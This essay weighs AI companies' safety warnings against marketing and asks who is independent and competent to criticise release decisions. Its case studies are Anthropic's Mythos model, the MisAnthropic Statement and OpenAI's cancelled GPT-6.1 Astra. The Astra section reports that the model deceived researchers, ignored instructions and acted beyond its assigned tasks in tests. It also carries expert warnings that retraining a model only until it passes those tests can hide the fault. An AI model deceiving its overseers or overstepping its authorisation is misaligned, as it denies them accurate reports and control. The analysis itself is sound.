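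Whether a company believed its warning or wanted only publicity, it would probably have released a model with safeguards as soon as it thought the safeguards worked, so the release is no evidence either way. Marcus would have had a much better argument if Anthropic had released the same model to everyone without new safeguards.

Marcus's inference therefore fails unless the safeguards were mostly for show, as he suggested when he wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on". Nine weeks is a short time to solve a problem that the company had described as unsolved, and the US government restricted both models that same month in a dispute over a way to bypass the safeguards. Marcus could strengthen his case with tests of how easily an attacker can bypass them.

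His original post was also more careful than his later one. In April he had called the demonstration a proof of concept that showed a need for better regulation and technical preparation but no immediate threat. The British tests support most of that assessment.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 18 August 2026, before it cancelled an unreliable model, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. It had found that Astra, a powerful model then in development, might pose critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the largest of the paused training runs under new safety and security requirements, but it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September.

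On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Alyssa Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and done things beyond its assigned tasks (Akshay Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report).

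OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The delay left OpenAI without that improvement, but it still had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and two others had come out the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Saying that a model lies about its work is poor advertising, and the fault was awkward for OpenAI to admit. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, and now the company was cancelling that model's successor partly for failing to do so. The announcement could still improve OpenAI's reputation. It came in the same month as the chief executives' calls for regulation, and it presented OpenAI as a company that puts safety before a launch date.

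OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release. Businesses want an agent that does what they ask and truthfully reports what it has done. A company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's concern for the public than it first appears.

The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* the next day. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. He warned that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict, so a small failure to respect limits could grow when many agents work together. But he said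 the published information did not show how likely this particular model was to cause harm.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news, but he wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to find out how OpenAI had made this one. OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by "staying in scope and authorisation". Barez took this phrase to mean that permission to pursue a goal is not permission to do anything that might help achieve it. He warned against just training the model until it passes the tests it failed, since it might still misbehave in situations those tests do not cover. To know whether the problem is fixed in GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders would therefore need results from new tests as well as the old ones.

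Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step, but said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli instead favoured slower deployment while research continues.

These three all objected that the public had to take OpenAI's word for how serious the fault was, but none suspected the company of inventing it. OpenAI had published much less evidence than Anthropic did about Mythos Preview, yet its claim met less suspicion, probably because the claim was less flattering.

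### Telling a warning from an advertisement

To judge whether a company believes its own warning, outsiders need evidence that is more likely if it does than if it only wants attention. Headlines, a jump in valuation and an eventual release are of little use, because all of them can also follow a sincere warning.

A company's claim that its model is dangerous is more informative when the company also publishes evidence that could weaken the claim, such as error rates or an account of how much humans helped the model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticises OpenAI for telling a frightening story about the model in its GPT-4 system card but leaving out the prompts and interventions from the humans who ran the experiment. The article calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". A company that wants the public to understand a danger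 has a reason to include these details, even if omitting them would make better advertising.

A sincere company should also be willing to let sceptics test the model. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute early access, and the institute published the limits of its results along with the impressive scores. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but Khlaaf's complaint still holds for independent experts who did not get access.

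The company can also commit itself in advance by stating what has to change before it will release the model. Anthropic promised better safeguards but did not say how well they would have to work. If it had named a test and a passing score in April, anyone could have checked in June whether it had kept to them. OpenAI could make the same kind of check possible by publishing the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet.

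How a company behaves in private also matters. A company that fears a model should guard its weights closely and limit what its own employees do with it, even when this brings no publicity. Outsiders can rarely observe these precautions, so they may need an auditor or a former employee to tell them.

Even good answers to all these questions would not prove that an announcement was free of marketing, since a company can sincerely fear its model and also want to sell it. The same fact can also serve as both a warning and a sales pitch. News that a model can find flaws experts missed for decades gives a hospital reason to repair its systems and a software company reason to buy the model. Anthropic's April announcement addressed both kinds of reader, with a warning about national security, record coding scores and a price list.

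## What makes a critic independent

A critic of an AI company is independent if they have no ties that would reward or punish them for reaching a particular conclusion. Critics, like the companies, can profit from what they say; a competitor, for instance, wins business when a rival looks reckless. Independence is a matter of degree, since most people who know enough about AI to criticise it in detail have some tie to the field.

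### Independent, neutral or right

People who work outside the industry are not always independent of it. A professor who owns shares in Anthropic loses money if a critical paper lowers their value. A former employee may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

An independent critic doesn't have to be neutral. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calls Anthropic "the most insidious AI company". Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* takes its title from the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage. Elmore is far from neutral, but a campaigner who takes no money from Anthropic and wants no job there has little to lose by attacking it.

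Critics can be right or wrong whether or not they are independent. Their independence matters more when other people can't check the criticism. Zhu's study of revised safety frameworks uses public documents, so readers can repeat the count regardless of who paid for it. When an evaluator reports on tests inside a company, readers have to take much more on trust, so they need to know what the evaluator stood to gain or lose.

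### Five kinds of tie

| Tie | How it could sway a critic | What the critic can disclose | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A harsh finding could cost the critic a contract, a grant or the value of shares | Sources and amounts of funding, and any shares | Payment from a common fund, fixed before the work starts |
| Access | The company can refuse to let the critic in next time | The terms of access, and who could edit the text | A legal or contractual right to enter and publish |
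| Career | The critic hopes for a job at the company, or used to work there | Job talks, past employers and agreements not to criticise | A waiting period between jobs, and a ban on such agreements |
| Rivalry | The critic gains when the company loses | Posts and investments at competitors | Stepping aside from judgments about competitors |
| Prior commitment | A change of mind would embarrass the critic and upset supporters | Earlier statements on the subject | A written standard, set before the critic sees the evidence |

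*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have a conflict of interest when they take payment from the developers they evaluate or sell them other services. It cites minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest).

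Career ties can last after someone has left a company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's report that Anthropic included concealed clauses forbidding criticism in severance agreements. The critic says the company backed down only after a public outcry about a similar practice at OpenAI.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but often a weak one, because readers who learn of a tie still don't know how much to discount what the critic says. It can also make the bias worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this gave more inflated advice than those who could hide it, and the volunteers did not discount it enough.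 Rules that remove a tie are therefore better than rules that only disclose it, if someone can pay for them.

### What funding does to conclusions

The best evidence on how funding affects conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to conclude in the product's favour (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60% of other studies favoured the product, about 80% of sponsored ones would.

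The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks. Their bias may therefore come from choices that these checks miss, such as testing a new drug against too low a dose of an old one, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. There may also be an innocent reason for part of the gap, which is that companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

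The gap can be far larger when a whole industry is defending its product. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75.

Neither study could assign funding at random, but an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat came close. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid for accuracy. These auditors were 80%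 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money alone.

The medical comparison best fits AI evaluators that a company chooses and pays. They may have even more room for bias than drug researchers, since they often decide what to test and how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability. Dave and colleagues add that clinical trials and aviation already have mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, so the medical figures come from a field with stronger safeguards than AI evaluation has.

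But we can't tell from these fields how large the effect would be in AI evaluation. With company funding, favourable conclusions were a third more common in drug research and seven times as common in the tobacco reviews, and the effect on AI evaluators might fall anywhere in that range or outside it. The figures also cover only company money, while many AI critics live on donations from foundations and wealthy individuals, who may prefer alarming conclusions to reassuring ones. Someone could measure any such bias by comparing how evaluators with different funders judge the same model.

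### Hard cases

For each tie, it helps to ask what the critic would lose by publishing the opposite conclusion.

An academic who gets research credits, meaning free use of a company's models, risks little by publishing a harsh paper if a university grant could easily replace the credits. If a whole laboratory depends on the company renewing them, the academic has a reason to soften a paper or pick a safer topic, even if nobody at the company asks. The academic should publish the value of the credits and say who decides on renewal. A company could reduce its influence by granting credits for several years and claiming no right to see papers before publication.

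Independence is harder for an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see unreleased models or internal records, because no grant can replace that access. METR is the main example, and its terms of access differ from one review to the next. It can reach independent conclusions in one review and still depend on the company for access to the next. METR criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic still let it test Mythos 5.1 later in the year. This is some evidence that criticism does not end access, though outsiders cannot see which evaluators a company never invited.

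A campaign group that has long demanded regulation may take nothing from the companies, but its donors and members expect it to keep up the pressure. Its reports deserve more trust if its method can produce results its supporters would dislike. The Future of Life Institute partly passes this test. Its outside reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade in its 2026 index, a C+. Three of the institute's leaders, including its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company, which is compatible with a grade that low.

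A rival's founder has the most obvious motive to criticise a company, but even a founder's interests can conflict. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the same statement, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, points out that Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm focused on AI safety research. SpaceX now owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, but it also earns money by renting Anthropic a data centre. Readers would learn more from a founder's current shareholdings than from the job title. Rivals also know where to look for faults, so their accusations are worth checking, but they are weak evidence on their own.

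### The MisAnthropic Statement

A coalition published the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

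Readers can check some of this without trusting the signatories. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is only partly fair, because it openly announced the end of its pause promise but left many smaller changes out of the announcement. The conclusion is harder to test because the signatories do not define a safe AI company, and Anthropic could be safer than every competitor and still not be safe.

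Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement and made more specific charges in its own announcement. Among other things, CAIS accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was less clear about its own part. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said that CAIS had "joined" a rare coalition. Six days later, its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said that CAIS had led the statement. Readers could have guessed this from the contact addresses on the statement's website. To judge a coalition's independence, readers need to know who assembled it, though CAIS's role doesn't affect whether the charges are true.

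Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, has had ties to other AI companies. He became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, and TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity, according to Fortune (2024). SCAI's contributor profile *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) still listed the xAI role in April 2025. Token pay without equity addresses financial conflicts about as well as any arrangement could, but it does not address rivalry, because an adviser may still want the company to do well. The list of signatories gives only his position at CAIS, so it does not show whether he still held either advisory post in November 2026.

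The timing suggests that the organisers wanted to reach investors. One innocent explanation is that people pay the most attention to a company's promises during a share offering, so its critics have the best chance of being heard then. xAI, like Anthropic, was a target of this tactic. Before SpaceX's share offering, former employees of AI companies wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. An article carried by Encode AI names Guidelight AI Standards as a co-author of the letter. Steven Adler and another former OpenAI employee founded this non-profit with money from private donors. But a competitor would also gain most from an attack in the days before an offering, so readers have more reason than usual to ask whether rivalry played a part.

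The organisers did not frighten investors away, if that was their aim. The offering raised more than $81 billion, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

Dellinger's article includes no reply from Anthropic. The company had earlier defended its record on regulation and its decision to drop the pause promise, but neither defence addresses the charge that it lobbied to weaken particular bills.

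### Agreement among opponents

Some signatories want to stop the development of superintelligence, while others want to speed it up. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside Émile Torres, one of that movement's best-known critics. Hendrycks considers this a strength. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," he said, but they all recognise the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is good for everyone.

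Rivalry with Anthropic cannot explain why everyone on the list signed, because some signatories don't compete with it. About half of the roughly 90 signatories at launch were academics, and a sceptic could exclude every technology company founder, the people with the most obvious interests, and still have most of the names.

Dellinger takes the opposite view, that the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign and that some of the signatures should carry a caveat. To see when this matters, suppose a reader gives a charge even odds of being true, and a careful signatory is three times as likely to sign a true charge as a false one. One signature raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second careful signatory with separate evidence raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second person would have signed any criticism of Anthropic, or only copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

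By this reasoning, a reader learns almost nothing new from Elmore's signature, because Elmore had already published a far harsher attack. A refusal to sign would have been more informative. The number of signatures is not much help either. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that there were about 430 on the evening of 19 November. Five days later there were more than 1,000, but most of the later signatories had probably read the same news as the earlier ones.

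Agreement between opponents is the strongest evidence when their biases would lead them to disagree on that point. Here their biases often favor the same conclusion. Verdon and the campaigners for a pause disagree about AI, but both already had reasons to oppose Anthropic. Verdon fears it will force safety requirements on everyone else, and the campaigners dislike it because it is building superintelligence.

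CAIS and Verdon may not mean the same thing by the charge about "self-serving regulation". CAIS complains that Anthropic has tried to weaken safety laws, while Verdon complains that Anthropic wants rules that would bind its competitors. A law that satisfied one of them might well outrage the other, so the breadth of the coalition adds very little support to this charge.

It adds more on the narrower claim that Anthropic is seeking power, on which the two camps seem to agree. Nathan Lambert, who advocates publishing model weights and founded Trillium Labs, also believes this but declined to sign the statement because it was "too strong for my taste". His position is useful evidence because he distinguished the part he accepted from the part he did not. A list of signatures doesn't show this, because each person has to accept or reject the whole text.

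Signatories can make their support more informative by giving their own reasons. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did so the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username (So8res, 2026). He argues that a company building a technology that threatens everyone must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to race, and that Anthropic has not. He does not claim to know whether building such a technology is moral if you can do it more safely than your competitors. Readers can assess his argument without knowing anything about the other signatories.

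### The groups that did not sign

Hendrycks also said that "numerous" AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". In his view, Anthropic has almost captured the organisations that are supposed to hold it to account.

This is second-hand evidence from the statement's main promoter, who gave no names or numbers. Groups that refuse an invitation may find it easier to say they are afraid than to tell the organiser that they dislike the text. But the fear is plausible, because AI safety is a small field and some of its donors have a stake in the company. The LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* names Moskovitz and Tallinn among Anthropic's early investors. Both have also given large sums to AI safety work.

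CAIS is an exception. According to VentureBeat, it received more than 90% of its funding in 2023 through Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz ran with his wife, Cari Tuna. Three years later, CAIS led a public attack on a company in which Moskovitz had invested. Either its donors had changed by then, or its tie to Moskovitz was weaker than Open Philanthropy's share of the funding suggests.

An outside researcher could test Hendrycks's claim with an anonymous survey. The results would support his claim if groups that depend on Anthropic or its investors privately endorsed the statement about as often as other groups did, but signed it much less often.

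If he is right, moderate experts who need Anthropic's goodwill stay silent, and the people who speak up are mostly those who don't need it, including committed campaigners and competitors. The public would then see Anthropic's critics as more partisan than they are as a group.

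## Who is competent and entitled to judge

A critic with no ties to any AI company may still know nothing about computer security. Standing, the right to have one's judgment taken seriously, can come from competence or from being affected by a decision. How much each should count depends on which part of the release decision the critic is judging. One part is estimating how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and the other is choosing how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits.

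### The bridge and the town

Suppose an engineer inspects an old bridge and puts the chance that it will collapse within a year at 1%. The townspeople would gain nothing by voting on that figure, because most of them know little about bridges. But the figure doesn't settle whether they have to accept the risk. Two residents who both believe the engineer can still disagree about that. One may find 1% tolerable because closing the bridge would slow down ambulances, while another may want it closed because her child crosses it every morning.

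Who makes the choice also matters, since the people who profit from the bridge may not be the ones who would suffer most if it fell. If a collapse would cost the owner $20 million and the townspeople $180 million, a 1% chance of collapse means an expected loss of $0.2 million for the owner and $1.8 million for the townspeople.

| | Gain from a year of keeping the bridge open | Expected loss | Balance |
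|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $2.5 million | $0.2 million | +$2.3 million |
| Townspeople | $0.5 million | $1.8 million | −$1.3 million |
| Together | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | +$1.0 million |

The owner would keep the bridge open and could truthfully say that the benefits exceed the risk, but the townspeople would close it. If the owner paid them $1.5 million, both sides would be better off, but an owner who decides alone doesn't have to offer it. The townspeople may also reject the calculation, because engineering can't determine what a life is worth in dollars.

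Frontier AI companies both estimate the risks of their models and decide whether to release them. In its risk reports, Anthropic estimates the danger from its models and also argues that their benefits justify it. The law leaves the release decision largely open. According to Just Security, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce serious risks, but neither the act nor its guidance specifies how much reduction is enough.

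In practice, estimating a risk overlaps with deciding whether it is acceptable. An engineer who calls a bridge "safe" has decided how low the chance of collapse must be to count as safe. An AI tester likewise has to decide how much evidence to demand before ruling out a dangerous ability, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. A biologist can estimate how much uncertainty remains but can't determine how much the public should accept. Specialists can separate the two judgments more clearly by publishing a range of estimates along with their verdict.

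### Doing the work and discussing it

Estimating the risk takes expertise, though not always the kind needed to build a model. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field competently with the people who work in it. Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics through long research on the physicists. According to a book review in *American Scientist*, he can pass for an expert in conversation but cannot do the experiments or the mathematics.

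Designing a test that brings out a model's full hacking ability takes contributory expertise, but interactional expertise can be enough to find a gap in a company's argument. Mowshowitz, for example, did not need to know how to design a biology test to ask what score would have put Anthropic's model over the threshold.

A general scientific qualification provides neither kind of expertise. Collins and Evans think scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their specialism. They also note that scientists just outside a specialism are often more certain about its findings than the specialists are, because they see only simplified accounts of the disputes. A famous computer scientist who has never worked with viruses therefore deserves little extra trust on biological weapons.

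Public demonstrations can mislead people into thinking they can judge safety. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and no wheels on the flask's wagon. Rails and wheels could both have made the crash more damaging.

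That December, two US agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel that was supposed to prevent fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. But the crash had been more severe than planned, and experts thought some passengers could have escaped. People who watched both crashes could end up too confident about the flask and too pessimistic about the fuel. A video of an AI model breaking into a network, or refusing to, can mislead viewers in the same way if they don't know how the company set up the test.

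### Choosing between experts

People who cannot assess the evidence can still try to assess the experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five things they can look at: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other assessments by people in the field, their interests and biases, and their past record.

A listener who cannot follow all the arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though a practised debater can create the same impression.

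Agreement between experts, such as signatures on a statement, is weak evidence if the experts only copy each other. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

Goldman cites another example from medicine of how studies' conclusions differ with their sponsors' interests. Of studies of new cancer drugs, 5% of those sponsored by companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with non-profit sponsors.

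Goldman thinks an expert's record may be the best guide, because predictions become easier to check with time. Most people cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone under a clear sky can see whether it happens. Outsiders can similarly check whether someone correctly predicted when AI models would be able to complete a given task.

Track records are much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per release and another puts it at 10%, and ten releases pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was about 90% if the first expert is right and about 35% if the second is. The result favours the first expert by odds of only about 2.6 to 1, so a reader who had good reasons to trust the second should not switch to the first on this evidence alone.

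### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found they did not have the promised effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills.

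Ballantyne thinks such trespassing is common because many questions draw on several fields at once. Judging whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon, for example, requires knowledge of biology, of language models, and of how attackers obtain materials and make mistakes. A machine-learning engineer at Anthropic may be trespassing on part of that question as much as an outside critic is.

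Trespassers can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne doubts that they can often justify any of these claims. To show that skills may not carry over, he cites a study of children in Brazil who could do the sums they needed to sell corn and peanuts on the street but failed at similar sums on paper at school. An expert also needs knowledge of the new field to notice what is missing. Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate unfamiliar questions but objects to their answering them confidently, and he suggests that people should never trespass alone. Anthropic did something similar when it paired biologists with specialists in language models for its crop-protection exercise.

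Others think Ballantyne is too strict. The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide whom a field belongs to, and complains that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of outside ideas. This objection is especially strong for frontier AI, where a firm rule against trespassing could mean that only a company's employees are allowed to discuss its models. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but require them to know how and to whom to defer.

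A milder rule is that critics should state the limits of their expertise. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who speak outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners might take it for expert testimony. Under this rule, a security researcher could criticise a company's biology tests as long as they tell readers which parts a biologist has checked.

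### What the specialists missed

People without formal qualifications sometimes know things that specialists do not. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* draws on long interviews with the sheep farmers there. Scientists at first expected no effects. In June the government banned sheep sales, expecting the ban to last three weeks, then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which lock caesium in. The hills have acid peat, where plants keep taking up the caesium and sheep keep eating it. According to Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, restrictions in the affected parts of the country lasted 26 years.

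The farmers knew their sheep and their land, though they did not discover the mistake about the soil. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that binds caesium, the farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the farmers knew the animals would strip the little there was within days.

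The farmers were not reliable on everything. Many blamed the nearby Sellafield nuclear site for the contamination, on evidence that was partly circumstantial. The scientists confidently blamed Chernobyl, then admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield.

Collins and Evans object to calling such people "lay experts". In their view, the farmers were simply experts without certificates, and their knowledge belonged to a small group, not to the public. To separate this knowledge from the farmers' rights as owners, they imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then own the sheep and have a claim to be heard about the losses, but the farmers would still have all the expertise.

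AIDS activists in the United States had much more influence than the Cumbrian farmers. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how the activists changed the way researchers tested drugs and became voting members of government committees overseeing AIDS drug development. They insisted that a clinical trial is a form of medical care as well as research. A researcher might mainly want a clear result, but a patient with a deadly disease might have joined the trial hoping to stay alive.

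The activists learned the language of the science and established themselves as political representatives of patients. They combined ethical arguments with scientific ones and took sides in researchers' existing disputes about methods. Epstein stresses that they had unusual advantages. Many were young and could expect to stay outwardly healthy for years after testing positive. Gay communities already had organisations, money and political experience, and their members included doctors and scientists. Few groups at risk from a new technology are so well prepared. Collins and Evans suggest that groups like the farmers could use an intermediary who understands both their knowledge and the scientists'.

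Scientists themselves have sometimes sought help from uncertified experts. When they doubted claims about the paranormal, they brought in stage magicians, who know how people fake results.

In AI, the people with comparable knowledge may include volunteers who maintain open-source software, staff who run hospital computers, and counsellors who work with suicidal teenagers. A hospital technician knows how long it takes to install a security update without interrupting care, and that delay affects how much damage a model that is good at hacking could do. An estimate of the damage may be badly wrong if it leaves out such knowledge, even though having it does not make the technician an expert on the model.

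### The claim of those who bear the risk

Before he became an AIDS activist, Martin Delaney took part in a drug trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The trial ended because of such side effects, though Delaney thought he had got a fair deal. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, he wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth running. He argued that the patient's body and future were at stake, but did not claim to know more about the drug than the doctors did.

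Giving affected people a say doesn't always favour caution. Delaney was asking for permission to take more risk, and a hospital might want a powerful model released sooner so that it can find flaws in its own systems. But Delaney would have borne most of the risk himself. When a company releases a model that can break into computers, many of the possible victims never agreed to use it and may gain nothing from it. They have a stronger complaint than a customer who knowingly buys a risky product.

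The claim that affected people have on a release decision is better understood as a right to have their interests weighed by someone with no stake in selling the model. It cannot give each of them a veto, because almost everyone bears some of the risk from a very capable model, and a single objector could then block any release, including one that would save lives. People who would benefit from the model have interests too.

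Defenders of the companies can reply that other businesses, such as carmakers, also endanger bystanders without asking for their consent. But carmakers must meet government safety standards, and pedestrians can vote for politicians who promise stricter ones. The comparison therefore supports private release decisions only within limits that the public has some power to change.

Collins and Evans distinguish between taking part by right and taking part as an expert. People who have rights because a decision affects them can appoint a representative or express their preferences in a vote or survey. Experts have to contribute in person, because nobody can exercise another person's skill. Collins's later work, summarised on Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* page, describes the final decision as "always a political decision" but rejects both populism and technocracy. On this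 view, a majority vote should not settle how likely an attack is, and specialists should not decide alone what likelihood is acceptable.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports broad support for regulating AI in a nationally representative online survey of Americans from 2023. People who trusted the government more or saw greater risks were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions.

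The survey took place before the disputes over Mythos Preview and Astra, so its results are a historical baseline. They also do not show whom people would choose to approve a particular model. Someone may support a ban because they trust neither the companies nor the government to manage the technology. A future survey could ask separately who should estimate the danger of a new model and who should decide whether to accept that danger. The same person might choose independent scientists for the estimate and elected officials for the decision.

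### What hypocrisy changes

A company can also respond to criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct. Igor Babuschkin, for example, signed the statement against Anthropic after co-founding xAI, another company that builds frontier models. Moral philosophers use the term "standing to blame" for the right to blame someone and expect an answer. They ask whether people can lose it by condemning a fault they excuse in themselves (hypocrisy) or a wrong they helped bring about (complicity).

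One common explanation of why hypocrites lose the right to blame others is that blame assumes both people are equally subject to the same rules, and the hypocrite claims an exemption. The accused can then reasonably refuse to answer to the hypocrite. This does not make the accused innocent, and others should still consider the accusation, just as drivers should brake if a reckless driver warns them that the bridge ahead has collapsed.

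A hypocritical critic may therefore have no right to demand an explanation from a company, but the company may still owe one to the people it put at risk. Some philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose even the right to demand an explanation. They argue that blame can protect victims and uphold a rule no matter who expresses it. On their view, hypocrites are wrong to spare themselves, and they should criticize themselves as well rather than stop criticizing others.

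Complicity can make a critic more useful. A former employee who helped release an unsafe model may have less right to condemn old colleagues but know much more about what they did. The employee can regain some of that right by admitting their own part and accepting criticism for it.

Much criticism of a release assigns no blame. A critic who argues that a safeguard is too weak is making a claim about the safeguard, and the critic's character matters only if readers have to take the claim on trust. Similarly, a company that calls for outside testing of every model but refuses to let outsiders test its own is hypocritical, but its argument for testing may still be right.

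### "Outsiders lack the information to judge"

A company might accept that its critics are intelligent and sincere, and that its decisions affect them, but object that they don't know enough. The argument goes like this:

1. Judging a release requires detailed knowledge of the tests, the safeguards and past failures.
2. Outsiders do not have this knowledge.
3. People without the knowledge should leave the judgment to those who have it.
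4. The company has it.

So outsiders should leave the judgment to the company.

The first premise is mostly right about estimating the risk, but not about deciding whether to accept it. To make that decision, the residents near the bridge need the engineer's estimate but not the measurements behind it. A critic can also show, using only published documents, that a company's conclusion does not follow from its evidence.

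The second premise is often true, especially for safeguards, but it need not stay true. Outsiders frequently lack information because a company has decided not to share it.

The third premise does not account for motives or for the possibility of giving the information to someone else. Defendants usually know better than anyone else whether they committed the crime, but courts do not let them decide the verdict. Instead, courts try to get the evidence to people with less at stake.

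The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Anthropic did not know that its models had broken into real systems until it reviewed its old tests. A company may also have the data but lack expertise in a relevant field, or it may have an incentive to interpret the data in its own favor.

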